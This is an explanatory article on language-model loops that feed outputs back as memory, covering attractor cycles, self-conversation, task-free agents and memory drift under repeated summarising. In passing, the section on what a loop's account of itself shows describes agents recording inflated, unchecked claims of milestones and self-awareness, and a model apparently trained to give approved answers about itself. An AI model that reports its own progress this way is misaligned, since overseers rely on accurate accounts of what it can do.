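# Language model loops that feed a model's own outputs back as memory, and what they show about self-improvement

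## What is a self-prompting loop, and what in it can change?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation. It keeps nothing between calls, so earlier text affects its answer only if that text is included in the new prompt. In a self-prompting loop, a second program calls the model, saves some of its output, puts the saved text into the next prompt and repeats, sometimes for three rounds and sometimes until someone stops it. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout, so only the text changes from one round to the next.

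In code, the whole thing is short:

```
memory = starting text
repeat:
    prompt   = instructions + task + selection from memory
    output   = model(prompt)          # frozen weights
    feedback = check(output)          # a test, a judge, a person, or nothing
    memory   = update(memory, output, feedback)
```

In notation it takes two lines:

```
y_t     = f(prompt(M_t, x_t))
M_{t+1} = U(M_t, y_t, feedback_t)
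```

Here `x_t` is the task at iteration `t`, `M_t` is the memory, `y_t` is the output, `f` is the model and `U` is the update rule. One pass through these lines is an iteration, and a whole sequence of iterations from a fresh start is a run. Du (2026) uses nearly the same pair of equations in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* and points out that the outputs determine what goes into the memory, and the memory shapes the next outputs. One bad entry can therefore spoil many later iterations.

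### A small loop, three times round

Take an invented case. A firm wants the dates on its invoices in the form year-month-day. The program gives the model one invoice at a time, compares the answer with the firm's ledger, and after a mistake asks the model to rewrite a short list of lessons. The first prompt reads:

```
Rewrite the invoice date as year-month-day.
Lessons from earlier invoices: none yet.
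Invoice: Bauer, Munich, 03/04/2025
```

The model answers 2025-03-04, but the ledger has 2025-04-03. The program shows the model both dates and asks for a lesson, which goes into the second prompt:

```
Rewrite the invoice date as year-month-day.
Lessons from earlier invoices: these invoices put the day before the month.
Invoice: Moreau, Lyon, 11/02/2025
```

This time the model answers 2025-02-11, the ledger agrees, and the program leaves the memory alone. So the third prompt carries the same lesson:

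```
Rewrite the invoice date as year-month-day.
Lessons from earlier invoices: these invoices put the day before the month.
Invoice: Hayes, Ohio, 05/06/2025
```

The model's third answer, 2025-06-05, is wrong because the American supplier meant 6 May. The error came from the same lesson that produced the second answer. After seeing the ledger entry, the model rewrites the lesson to say that European suppliers write the day first and American suppliers write the month first.

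Small changes to the program would have changed the result. Without the ledger, the model would have had to judge its own first answer, and 2025-03-04 looks correct. If the program had stored the Munich and Lyon invoices with their correct dates instead of a lesson, the third prompt would have contained no false rule, but it would have been longer, and later prompts would have kept growing. If the program had added the new lesson without removing the old one, the fourth prompt would have contained both, one of them false.

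### Where these loops came from

People wanted programs that could edit their own methods decades before language models existed. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace one line of this idea to EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, which stored its problem-solving rules as pieces of code that it could alter and test. They note that EURISKO's practical success depended heavily on its user, who read the results and threw out unproductive rules. The main question about a self-prompting loop is still who supplies that judgement.

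The language-model versions arrived almost together, in March and April 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had a model write itself a note after a failed attempt and then try the same task again. *Generative Agents* (2023) put 25 simulated characters into a small town, each with a growing record of what it had seen and done. (Du credits that system with months of coherent social behaviour; the end-to-end analysis in *Generative Agents* covered two days of game time.)

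Two more loops, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, came from outside research. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March, and that Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor who was new to publishing code, wrote what became BabyAGI. BabyAGI takes the first task from a list, has the model carry it out, stores the result, and has the model write new tasks based on that result and a fixed objective. The original version did not act on its own answers; other developers added that ability. The documentation for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* lists long-term and short-term memory among its features. Programs like these could keep the model's earlier responses in a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. The computer scientist Oren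 Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate danger was a large bill.

By 2026, memory was engineered as a separate component. Du describes mixed stores as the norm in production, and gives MemGPT as an example. It has a small memory in the prompt, a searchable database of past exchanges, and an archive. The model calls functions to add to the prompt memory or search the archive. Other methods specialise in lessons from past work. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, re-tested two of them on agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Agent Workflow Memory has the model write reusable step-by-step procedures from successful attempts, and puts all of them into later prompts. ReasoningBank draws looser lessons from both failures and successes, and retrieves only the ones that seem relevant.

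### What is in the memory, and who decides

The simplest thing to store is a raw episode, an unsummarised record of one attempt and its outcome. A reflection is the model's comment on one or more episodes, such as a guess at why an attempt failed. A summary condenses many episodes into a shorter text. A skill is a procedure that a later iteration can follow or run. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, stores its skills as working JavaScript. Du divides memory in much the same way, using the terms episodic, semantic and procedural memory from psychology. Du considers the step from episodes to general knowledge the weak point because it usually depends on a developer's rule or a periodic summary by the model, both of which are hard to validate.

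A model can choose badly when its memory holds only raw records. In *Generative Agents*, a character called Klaus had to name the acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with. With only observations in memory, the model picked Wolfgang, the neighbour Klaus met most often, though only ever in passing. When the memory also held reflections, including one about Klaus's devotion to research, the model picked Maria, who shared that interest. Summarising everything didn't solve the problem either, since a summary of all of another character's experiences produced a bland answer about what she cared about, while a handful of well-chosen records produced a specific one. Shinn and colleagues compared raw records with reflections more directly, on 100 questions that require evidence from several documents. They first put the record of the latest attempt into the prompt and then added a written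 reflection on it. Adding the reflection raised the score by a further 8 percentage points.

A memory that outgrows the prompt also needs a rule for selecting from it. The one in *Generative Agents* is a plain sum:

```
score = recency + importance + relevance
```

Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the record. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns once, when the record enters the store. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the present situation. The program rescales each term to run from 0 to 1 and puts the highest-scoring records that fit into the prompt. The model's initial importance rating therefore helps determine which records it reads much later.

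The update rule, which determines how new text enters the memory, can also change. Madaan and colleagues append new text, so each revision prompt contains every earlier draft of the item and every criticism of it. Shinn and colleagues also append, but usually keep only one to three reflections because models at the time could read so little text at once. In the simulated town, the model reflects whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It gets the latest 100 records, proposes questions about them, and writes insights that cite the records they are based on. The program stores these insights alongside the original records, so a reader can check an insight against its evidence. If the update rule replaces old text with new, readers can no longer do this, and repeated rewriting tends to lose detail.

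Fixed rules can determine when all this happens (summarise every so many turns, delete after so many days), or the model can decide, as in MemGPT. Du describes a newer option, which is to train a model to manage its memory well. That training changes the weights, but it happens before the loop starts, so the weights can still stay frozen while the loop runs.

The last choice is where the feedback comes from. For the document questions, Shinn and colleagues used a program that compared the answer with the reference answer. For AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator, one version used a crude hand-written rule that made the agent stop and reflect if it repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. Another version had a model judge the attempt. The comparison with a reference answer is outside feedback in the strict sense,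 because it brings in information the model did not produce. A model's verdict on its own work adds no such information, and whether such verdicts help is a separate, much-disputed question.

Many loops combine outside feedback with the model's own text. The game engine in *Generative Agents* gives each character information about nearby characters and objects, which looks like outside feedback. But when a character uses an object, the program prompts the language model for the object's new state, so part of the world that the characters observe is also the model's own text. By contrast, Ye and colleagues gave the memory-writing step the true result of each task. Earlier work on the two methods had used a model as judge, and Ye and colleagues found its verdicts noisy enough to confuse the analysis.

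### Why frozen weights do not settle the matter

A loop can get better at a task even if the model `f` never changes, because the model answers using its memory, and the same weights give different answers to the same question when the memory is different. The weights still limit what the model can do with any text it reads, so a true lesson is useless if the model cannot apply it. Ren and colleagues define an agent as the model's parameters together with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around them. Improvement can come from changing either. They also liken the way a model uses its prompt to a temporary change of weights that disappears with the prompt.

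In the invoice case, the gain clearly comes from outside feedback, because the ledger showed how Bauer in Munich writes dates and no amount of training on general text would have. Loops without outside feedback are harder to assess, since the model could already write everything in the memory. Any gain must then come from the extra calls. For example, a later call can start from a finished draft.

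It helps to keep apart three levels of gain, because people use "self-improvement" for all of them.

*Better output* means that the item under revision improved. Madaan and colleagues asked models to make slow programs faster. Averaged over three models, the share of programs successfully sped up rose from 22.0% for the initial output to 28.8% after three rounds of revision, with most of the increase in the first round. Nothing carries over to the next program. The best-known result of Shinn and colleagues is also at this level, although their loop keeps a memory between attempts. Their agent completed 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks over up to 12 successive trials at those same tasks. The version without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials, so the reflections did help, but with tasks the agent had already failed.

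*Better system* means that the model with its memory does better on new tasks. Ye and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks. Their agent passed 54.8% of the tasks without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank, a gain of 1.5 points that was not statistically significant over three runs. The default order runs from easy tasks to hard ones. When they shuffled the tasks, the memory lowered the pass rate by 4.5 points on average. Each task was new when the agent met it, so the experiment does measure performance on new tasks, but a stricter test would use held-out tasks, whose attempts and scores never enter the memory.

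*Better improver* means that the loop has improved its own way of improving, so later gains come faster or use fewer resources. Two systems in the survey by Ren and colleagues are designed for this. Promptbreeder keeps a population of task prompts and has a model vary both the prompts and the instructions for varying them. metaTextGrad has a model rewrite the instructions that another step uses to criticise and correct prompts. A high final score from either system would not be enough to show this kind of improvement, because ordinary search over prompts also raises scores. Showing it would require running the original and evolved instructions on the same new problem with the same resources and comparing their progress.

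### Why this is not model collapse

Model collapse is a well-known worry about models that consume their own output, but it concerns repeated training rather than self-prompting loops. It can happen when researchers train a model on text that an earlier model wrote, train the next model on the output of that one, and continue for several generations. Each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's writing. Rare things missing from the sample are then missing from the new weights, so the next sample is narrower, and the errors add up.

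A self-prompting loop does not retrain the model, so the model at iteration 500 is the same as at iteration 1, and deleting the memory restores the original behaviour. Ren and colleagues count this as one practical advantage of changing the scaffold and leaving the weights alone. Updates are quick and easy to undo, and a program that keeps old versions can return to one that worked. The rates and thresholds from collapse experiments do not apply to these loops, because they describe how errors build up through repeated training. A loop can still lose rare details or grow repetitive, but this happens through what its update rule keeps and what its next prompt contains, so it has to be measured in loops. If a developer later trains a model on a loop's transcripts, the weights change and the findings about collapse become relevant again.

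## What happens when a model keeps reading its own output?

The simplest self-prompting loop has no task score and no outside feedback. The program gives the model a sentence with an instruction such as "rewrite this", replaces the sentence with the model's answer, and repeats. The loop's only memory is the last output. Because the loop has no goal, we can't judge whether it succeeds, but it shows how text changes when only the model and the prompt act on it.

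Researchers describe these loops using terms from dynamical systems, the mathematics of processes that repeatedly apply one rule to its own result. An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that such a process approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. For example, if you repeatedly press the cosine key on a calculator set to radians, the display approaches 0.739 from any starting number. A language model picks words partly at random and almost never writes the same text twice, so an attractor here is a kind of text, and finding one depends on how the researcher measures similarity between texts.

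### Settling, cycling and wandering

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, measured how similar outputs were in meaning. A separate model turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Local similarity compares each output with the one before it, and global similarity compares it with the starting text. Dispersion is the distance from the centre of a group of outputs to its farthest member. A cluster is a stretch of consecutive iterations in which neighbouring outputs are similar and dispersion is small, with some allowance for outliers.

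Tacheny uses clusters to define three regimes. A contractive loop eventually enters one cluster and stays there. An oscillatory loop moves back and forth among a few clusters, and an exploratory loop never settles.

The experiment ran two loops of 50 iterations on a small model, deepseek-r1:8b. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In the first loop, the prompt asked for a slightly more fluent sentence with exactly the same meaning. Local similarity stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the starting sentence levelled off near 0.75. At a middle setting of the clustering rule, the loop passed through one cluster up to iteration 18 and stayed in a second from iteration 21 to the end. In the second loop, the prompt asked the model to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Local similarity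 fluctuated, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the starting sentence was mostly below 0.2, and no cluster appeared at any setting. Tacheny classed the first loop as contractive and the second as exploratory, and reported no oscillation.

The outputs, which Tacheny prints in full, suggest that the negation loop oscillated. By the third iteration, the sentences no longer mention music. From iteration 20 to 50, reality or truth is described as fluid, subjective or chaotic in every even-numbered sentence and as fixed, objective or orderly in every odd-numbered one. The cluster rule could not detect this because it requires neighbouring outputs to be alike, and in a two-step cycle they are opposites. Detecting the cycle requires comparing each output with the one two steps back.

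Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, made that comparison. They had eight models paraphrase their own paraphrases for 15 rounds, using 1,000 English sentences and, for some of the models, 400 Chinese ones. They measured difference in wording, by counting the character edits needed to turn one text into another and scaling the count to run from 0 to 1. Their score for a two-step cycle is:

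```
periodicity = 1 - average difference between T_i and T_(i-2)
```

Here `T_i` is the paraphrase at round `i`, and a score of 1 means every paraphrase exactly repeats the one two rounds earlier. On the English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. In one GPT-4o-mini chain about the Senate filibuster, "serves as a safeguard" in round 7 became "acts as a protection" in round 8 and changed back in round 9.

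Their explanation is that paraphrase is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model with strong preferences will tend to go back to A. As the rounds went on, each text did become easier for the models to predict, both from the one before it and from the one after it. Other reversible tasks gave similar cycles, with a score of 0.87 for translation back and forth and 0.86 for polishing. The cycle persisted when prompts were picked at random from a set of four, and when four models took turns. However, the set-up favours repetition because the program kept the most probable of ten candidates at each round, while most loops take a single random sample.

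When a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output, the meaning can converge while the wording keeps changing. In Tacheny's rewriting loop, the sentence alternates without a break between "bridge cultural divides" and "transcend cultural boundaries" from iteration 3 to iteration 13. A program set to stop when two successive outputs matched would have kept running. A loop that settles can still change the content. The prompt's instruction was to keep exactly the same meaning, but by iteration 50 the sentence had acquired a "shared emotional experience", and "generations" had become "time zones".

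### The telephone game

Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied this kind of change in people by passing a story from person to person and examining the final version. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) replaced the people with copies of a language model. Each copy received the previous copy's text and one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing the meaning, take inspiration from it to write something new, or continue it. Each chain ran for 50 steps, starting from one of 20 human-written texts. The experiment used six models of the time and repeated each combination five times.

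They tracked four properties of the text: toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start, and they read the attractor off the line:

```
end      = intercept + slope * start
position = intercept / (1 - slope)
strength = 1 - slope
```

In a hypothetical example, the intercept for length is 400 characters and the slope is 0.2. A text of 2,000 characters then ends at 800, and a text of 100 ends at 420. A text of 500 stays at 500, so the attractor's position is 500 characters. Its strength is one minus the slope, or 0.8.

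Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to almost nothing. The pull toward attractors was strongest when the model had to continue the text and weakest when it had to rephrase it, so a looser instruction leaves more of the outcome to the model's own tendencies. The first step often predicted later ones poorly. When the models had to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

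A high strength doesn't mean that the chains gathered around any value, because the measure only records how little their final values depend on their starting values. If the final values were scattered at random, the slope would be zero and the strength would be a perfect 1. For positivity, the chains of both Llama models ended in two separate groups, which a single position cannot describe. The toxicity finding doesn't depend on the fitted line, since the values bunched up near zero.

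*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) tested how much accuracy depends on the instruction to be accurate. It repeated a different telephone-game study, by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which 15 agents passed on a message and the prompt told each of them to be as accurate as possible. It compared that version with a neutral one, which dropped the instruction, and one that asked for inaccuracy. The message lost its original meaning significantly faster in the neutral chain, so at least part of the accuracy in the earlier study came from the prompt. The paper also reports no significant difference between the neutral chain and the deliberately inaccurate one (p = 0.079). This is weaker evidence, because the estimated gap between those two chains was larger than the gap between the accurate and neutral ones, though much less certain. The neutral chain may well have preserved the message better than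 the inaccurate one.

### How far identical runs drift apart

If a developer changes a loop and its final text is different, the change may not be the cause. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how often loops diverge without any change. Kaplanski ran pairs of 30-step loops on gpt-4o-mini from the same prompt, with only the random choice of words differing, and sorted the final texts into a handful of clusters. In the main setting, where each output joined a growing transcript, about 35% of these pairs ended in different clusters.

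That figure comes from one model, one set-up and one way of drawing the clusters, and finer clusters would separate more pairs. But any experiment that compares a changed loop with an unchanged one needs a similar baseline for its own set-up. Task scores also vary between identical runs, which matters for claims of improvement. Kaplanski also inserted outside text into the middle of runs. At most about 67% of the disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed counterparts, and after subtracting the 35% baseline, only about 32 percentage points could be due to the insertion. Much of the movement was also temporary, with the text moving away and then coming back.

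The update rule explained much of the apparent instability. In loops that replace their memory with the latest output, the program wrote the inserted text over the memory, so the next state was necessarily different, and almost every insertion changed where the loop ended. When Kaplanski showed the model the same kind of text for one step without saving it, only 12 to 32% of the replace loops changed cluster. In loops that append, whether the text was saved or only shown made much less difference.

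The experimenter's choices of how much of the transcript to keep and how long to run the loops also affected the results. In one version, the program kept only the last 12,000 characters, and the inserted text had usually dropped out before the final measurement. An odd dip in one measure at the end of 30 steps shrank by 73% when the loops ran for another 50. Anyone using a loop to judge whether a model is stable should therefore know both settings.

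### Models in conversation with themselves

Two copies of the same model in conversation also form a loop, since the same weights produce every word after the opening. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between two copies on 20 controversial topics, with one copy arguing for and the other against. They subtracted the average embedding for each topic so that the remainder reflected how the models wrote more than what they wrote about. Conversations by different models started in the same region of embedding space and moved apart. This also happened when both copies were neutral discussants. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three different random seeds, each model ended in roughly the same place every time.

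Their numerical score for this separation is less convincing than their plots. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance between two groups includes the spread within each of them, so the score can never fall below 1, and two equally spread groups lying exactly on top of each other would score 2. Four of the eight models scored above 2, with Gemini Flash the highest at 4.08, and the other four scored below 2. The main support for separate end regions is therefore the plotted paths and the repeats.

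Ko and Geiping also paired different models and found that some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily changed by whichever model it talked to.

The best-known self-conversations come from Anthropic, whose system card for Claude Opus 4 (the report published alongside the model) described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of the conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and a very small vocabulary. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, the interviewer read them a sample that begins "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn". One proposed explanation, reported by Ko and Geiping, is that each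 copy responds with slightly more warmth than it received. If each reply were 5% more effusive than the last, effusiveness would more than quadruple over 30 replies. Ko and Geiping still describe the phenomenon as poorly understood.

Later Claude models tend to end up elsewhere. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models, after an opening that told them they could act freely. The most common topic differed widely:

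| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

*Section 7* of the same summary adds that 55% of the Mythos Preview conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself, without collapsing into emoji or bliss. The 35% for Opus 4 is consistent with the earlier 90%, because one figure counts main topics and the other counts conversations that followed a particular course. The procedure was the same for every model, but the end point changed from one version of Claude to the next, so bliss isn't simply where language models go when left to talk.

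### Agents told to do what they want

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the partner and gave the model a memory. The prompt described it as a "task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" that could do what it wanted. At the end of each cycle, Szeider's word for an iteration, the model wrote a private note that the program returned to it at the start of the next. It could also save and search memories, and send messages to a human operator, who answered only when asked. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

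| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic production: invents a project and works on it | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Methodological self-inquiry: runs experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Recursive conceptualisation: philosophises about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

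One o3 run spent its ten cycles on an algorithm modelled on ant colonies, with a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It wrote a Python simulation that it had no means of running, then read through the code and listed four bugs. An Opus run started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and moved on to Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness. None of the 18 runs included a request for more capabilities or a complaint about the model's limits.

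A smaller model made much duller choices when it was free to pick its own tasks. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent built on Qwen3-4B that chose its own tasks and kept notes in a file. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to detect square numbers, all common exercises in training data. It also repeated tasks because it sometimes saved a result without saving which task the result belonged to. Storing the task, the action and the outcome together led to the most varied choices. Repetition that looks like a model's fixed preference can therefore come from incomplete notes.

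### What a loop's account of itself is evidence of

Several of Szeider's agents wrote that they were growing. In one run, a Gemini agent built what it called a self-model, described this as a "significant milestone", and wrote that making a prediction about itself felt like a new level of self-awareness. In another, an Opus agent discussed what kind of consciousness it might have. Such statements appeared repeatedly across runs, though nobody had explicitly asked for them.

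There is a reasonable case for treating such statements as evidence of stable tendencies in the models. All three Opus runs turned to philosophy, and all six GPT-5 and o3 runs turned to projects. Randomly shuffling Szeider's 18 labels would leave three or more of the six models with matching labels across their own runs only about 1% of the time. Ko and Geiping found model-specific end regions with a different method, and the Claude conversations also differ by model. This is useful to know when running agents unattended, since an agent that finishes its task early may well show the same tendencies.

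The sample is small, however, and the set-up encouraged some of this behavior. Calling a model an autonomous agent with no task encourages it to write about being one. The operator also influenced the runs. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. The Opus agent took its closing theme of finitude from an operator's remark about being mortal. Sonnet and Opus sent about eight messages per run, while o3 sent fewer than one, so the models that wrote most about themselves also tended to receive the most human input. Szeider also ran the models at low temperatures, which reduces randomness in word choice and makes repeated runs more alike, though Grok still produced all three patterns at temperature zero.

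These tendencies are poor evidence of whether a statement is true. Szeider tested this by asking all six models to rate every run's history on a scale of experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human). Szeider switched the model after the tenth cycle, so that the new model received another model's history as if it were its own and then rated "itself". Grok's ratings averaged 1.0 after its own histories and 9.3 after Sonnet's. GPT-5 never averaged above 3.7 for any model's histories, and Sonnet never averaged below 5.0. The ratings agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.23, and the same history could receive anything from 1 to 9. The ratings therefore depend on the text in the prompt and the tendencies of the model reading it, and do not measure experience.

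This applies equally to denials, because training can teach a model to say that it has no experience or to sound calmly uncertain about it. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on a later Claude system card, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 appears to have learned to give approved answers about itself. Szeider attributes the self-referential behaviour to patterns in human-written training text and makes no claim about consciousness.

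Once a note about a milestone is in the memory, later iterations read it as part of their history and can build on it. The agent's account of its progress can then get longer and more confident even if it can't do anything new. Checking for new abilities requires tests outside the transcript. Nachkov and colleagues ran a simple test on their small agent, which could answer questions about the program in its working directory but failed when they phrased the same kind of question as being about the agent itself.

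The Gemini agent also tested itself by predicting that its first action in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator about predictability in complex systems. Instead, it first read its self-model from memory. It called the failure an "exciting discovery", attributed it to a pull towards its core identity, and made a broader prediction, that it would start the next cycle with some kind of internal reflection. The run ended before anyone could check the new prediction.

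## What does repeated summarising do to the memory?

The loops in the previous section carried forward their latest output or a growing transcript. An agent that works through hundreds of tasks can't carry everything, so many designs have the model rewrite its past attempts into shorter lessons, a step called consolidation. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish semantic drift, the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising, from procedural drift, the reinforcement of poor routines. They describe their remedy as a conceptual architecture, so the measurements have to come from other studies.

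### One rewrite, step by step

Three more invented records from the invoice loop show what happens in a single consolidation:

```
Hayes, Ohio      05/06/2025    ledger: 6 May
Hayes, Dublin    07/08/2025    ledger: 7 August
Carter, Texas    09/10/2025    ledger: 10 September
```

The model has to fit these into its list of lessons. It first groups the records, and because two of them share a supplier name, it treats all three as American. It then drops detail, including the cities and the dates as printed, and generalises what is left into a rule, "Hayes and Carter write the month first". Finally, the program overwrites the old list with the new one and deletes the records. The model will get the date wrong on the next invoice from Dublin, and nobody reading the memory can see why, because the one record that contradicted the rule is gone.

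Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found errors of this sort in the memories of working agents. When a model had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step, it regularly merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle, though it could keep the kinds apart when allowed to store the records unchanged. In AlfWorld, lessons about putting an object somewhere became so general that they misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. In ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments, one entry advised using a lighter on a marshmallow "when boiling is not possible". A narrow range of examples caused the opposite error, producing memories that worked on exact repeats of the original puzzles but failed on simple variations.

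A small model gives a feel for how fast detail can disappear. Suppose that each detail has a 98% chance of surviving a rewrite, regardless of what happens to the other details and of how many rewrites it has already survived:

```
share left after n rewrites = 0.98^n
0.98^35 = 0.49
0.98^50 = 0.36
```

Half the details are gone after 35 rewrites, and only about 36% survive 50, even though each rewrite looks nearly perfect.

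Real details are not lost independently, and some are much easier to lose than others. If half of them survive each rewrite with probability 0.999 and the other half with probability 0.961, the first rewrite still loses 2% on average, but 54% are left after 50 because most of the losses come from the fragile half. Details can also disappear together. If each rewrite had a 2% chance of wiping the whole memory and otherwise left it alone, the average after 50 rewrites would still be 36%, but any single run would have kept everything or nothing. Details also depend on one another, as when losing the word "Dublin" turned a true lesson into a false one. The formula counts only omissions, so it doesn't account for false rules that the model adds.

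### Context collapse

Repeated summarising can erase many details at once, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues call context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025). They studied Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model rewrites its whole memory after each task, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email and a file system. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. After one more rewrite, the memory held 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the agent scored without any memory.

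The rewrite removed more than 99% of the text. The agent did worse with the remaining 122 tokens than with an empty memory, so they must have misled it or at least distracted it. This is a single, striking case, though. In the main results, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 65.5% and the plain agent scored 63.7% on the same tasks, so sudden collapse is a risk of full rewriting but probably not its usual outcome.

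A related problem is brevity bias, in which automatic prompt improvement tends to settle on short, generic instructions. *Agentic Context Engineering* gives an example from a study by Gao and colleagues (2025), in which methods for improving a prompt about software tests kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That instruction could apply to any program, so it omits the details specific to the program being tested.

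ACE, the system proposed as a remedy in the same paper, stores the memory as a list of separate items and never lets the model rewrite the whole list. Each item has an identifier and two counters for how often it helped or misled the model. One call to the model attempts the task and marks which items were useful. Another call draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into a few new or corrected items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, and an embedding comparison removes near-duplicates. A bad edit to one item therefore can't wipe out the rest.

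On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score of an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4% when it could learn from training tasks with known answers. Filling the prompt with training examples instead gave 46.0%. When the researchers removed ACE's separate reflection step and its repeated passes over the training tasks, three quarters of the gain remained. ACE's edits also take little time. On one financial task, it took 5,503 seconds to adapt, compared with 65,104 for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

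Itemised edits protect what is already in the memory, but they don't check whether it is true. On the same financial task, which involves labelling terms in company filings with one of 139 categories, ACE's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it had no correct answers to learn from. On a second financial task, which involves calculation, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5%, also without correct answers.

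### Forgetting how to solve solved problems

The most direct test of consolidation gives the model only correct information. Zhang and colleagues used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which the model sees pairs of coloured grids before and after a change and has to work out the rule. They generated their own puzzles by combining six ways of selecting objects in a grid, such as everything inside a frame, with seven ways of changing them, such as recolouring. The model answers with a short Python function that a program can run and check.

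Researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, then had it build a memory from the correct solutions. In the one-pass version, the model consolidated all the solutions together, while in the streamed version it updated the memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds, the model could solve 18 of the 19 puzzles with the one-pass memory, but only 10 with the streamed memory. Both versions used the same correct solutions, so the difference came from how the model processed them.

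Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of the loss. They write in the abstract that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of these puzzles, but in the body that it failed on 46% and its accuracy fell to 54%. The model solved 10 of 19 (52.6%) and failed on nearly half (47.4%), so the abstract seems to present the success rate as the failure rate.

They then repeated the experiment ten times. The streamed memory averaged 55.8%, close to the original result, but the one-pass memory averaged 70.0%. Streaming was still worse, though the gap shrank from 42 percentage points to 14. Part of the fall from 100% comes from how the puzzles were chosen. A model's answers vary from run to run, so it will usually score lower the second time on puzzles chosen because it solved them all, even if nothing else changes.

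A larger set gives a fairer baseline. It contains the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Streamed, after round 1 | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Streamed, after round 10 | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The way they chose the set guarantees the 33 of 33 in the first row. But even a puzzle that the model solves only 40% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of going unsolved in ten attempts, so bad luck can't explain why 11 puzzles went unsolved after a single round. The first consolidation left the model unable to solve those puzzles but made it more reliable on the other two thirds, a gain that isn't visible in the averages. After round 1, its accuracy on the 22 puzzles it could still solve was about 83%, while without memory the average over the whole set was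 under 60%. By round 10, accuracy on the puzzles it could still solve had dropped to about 64%.

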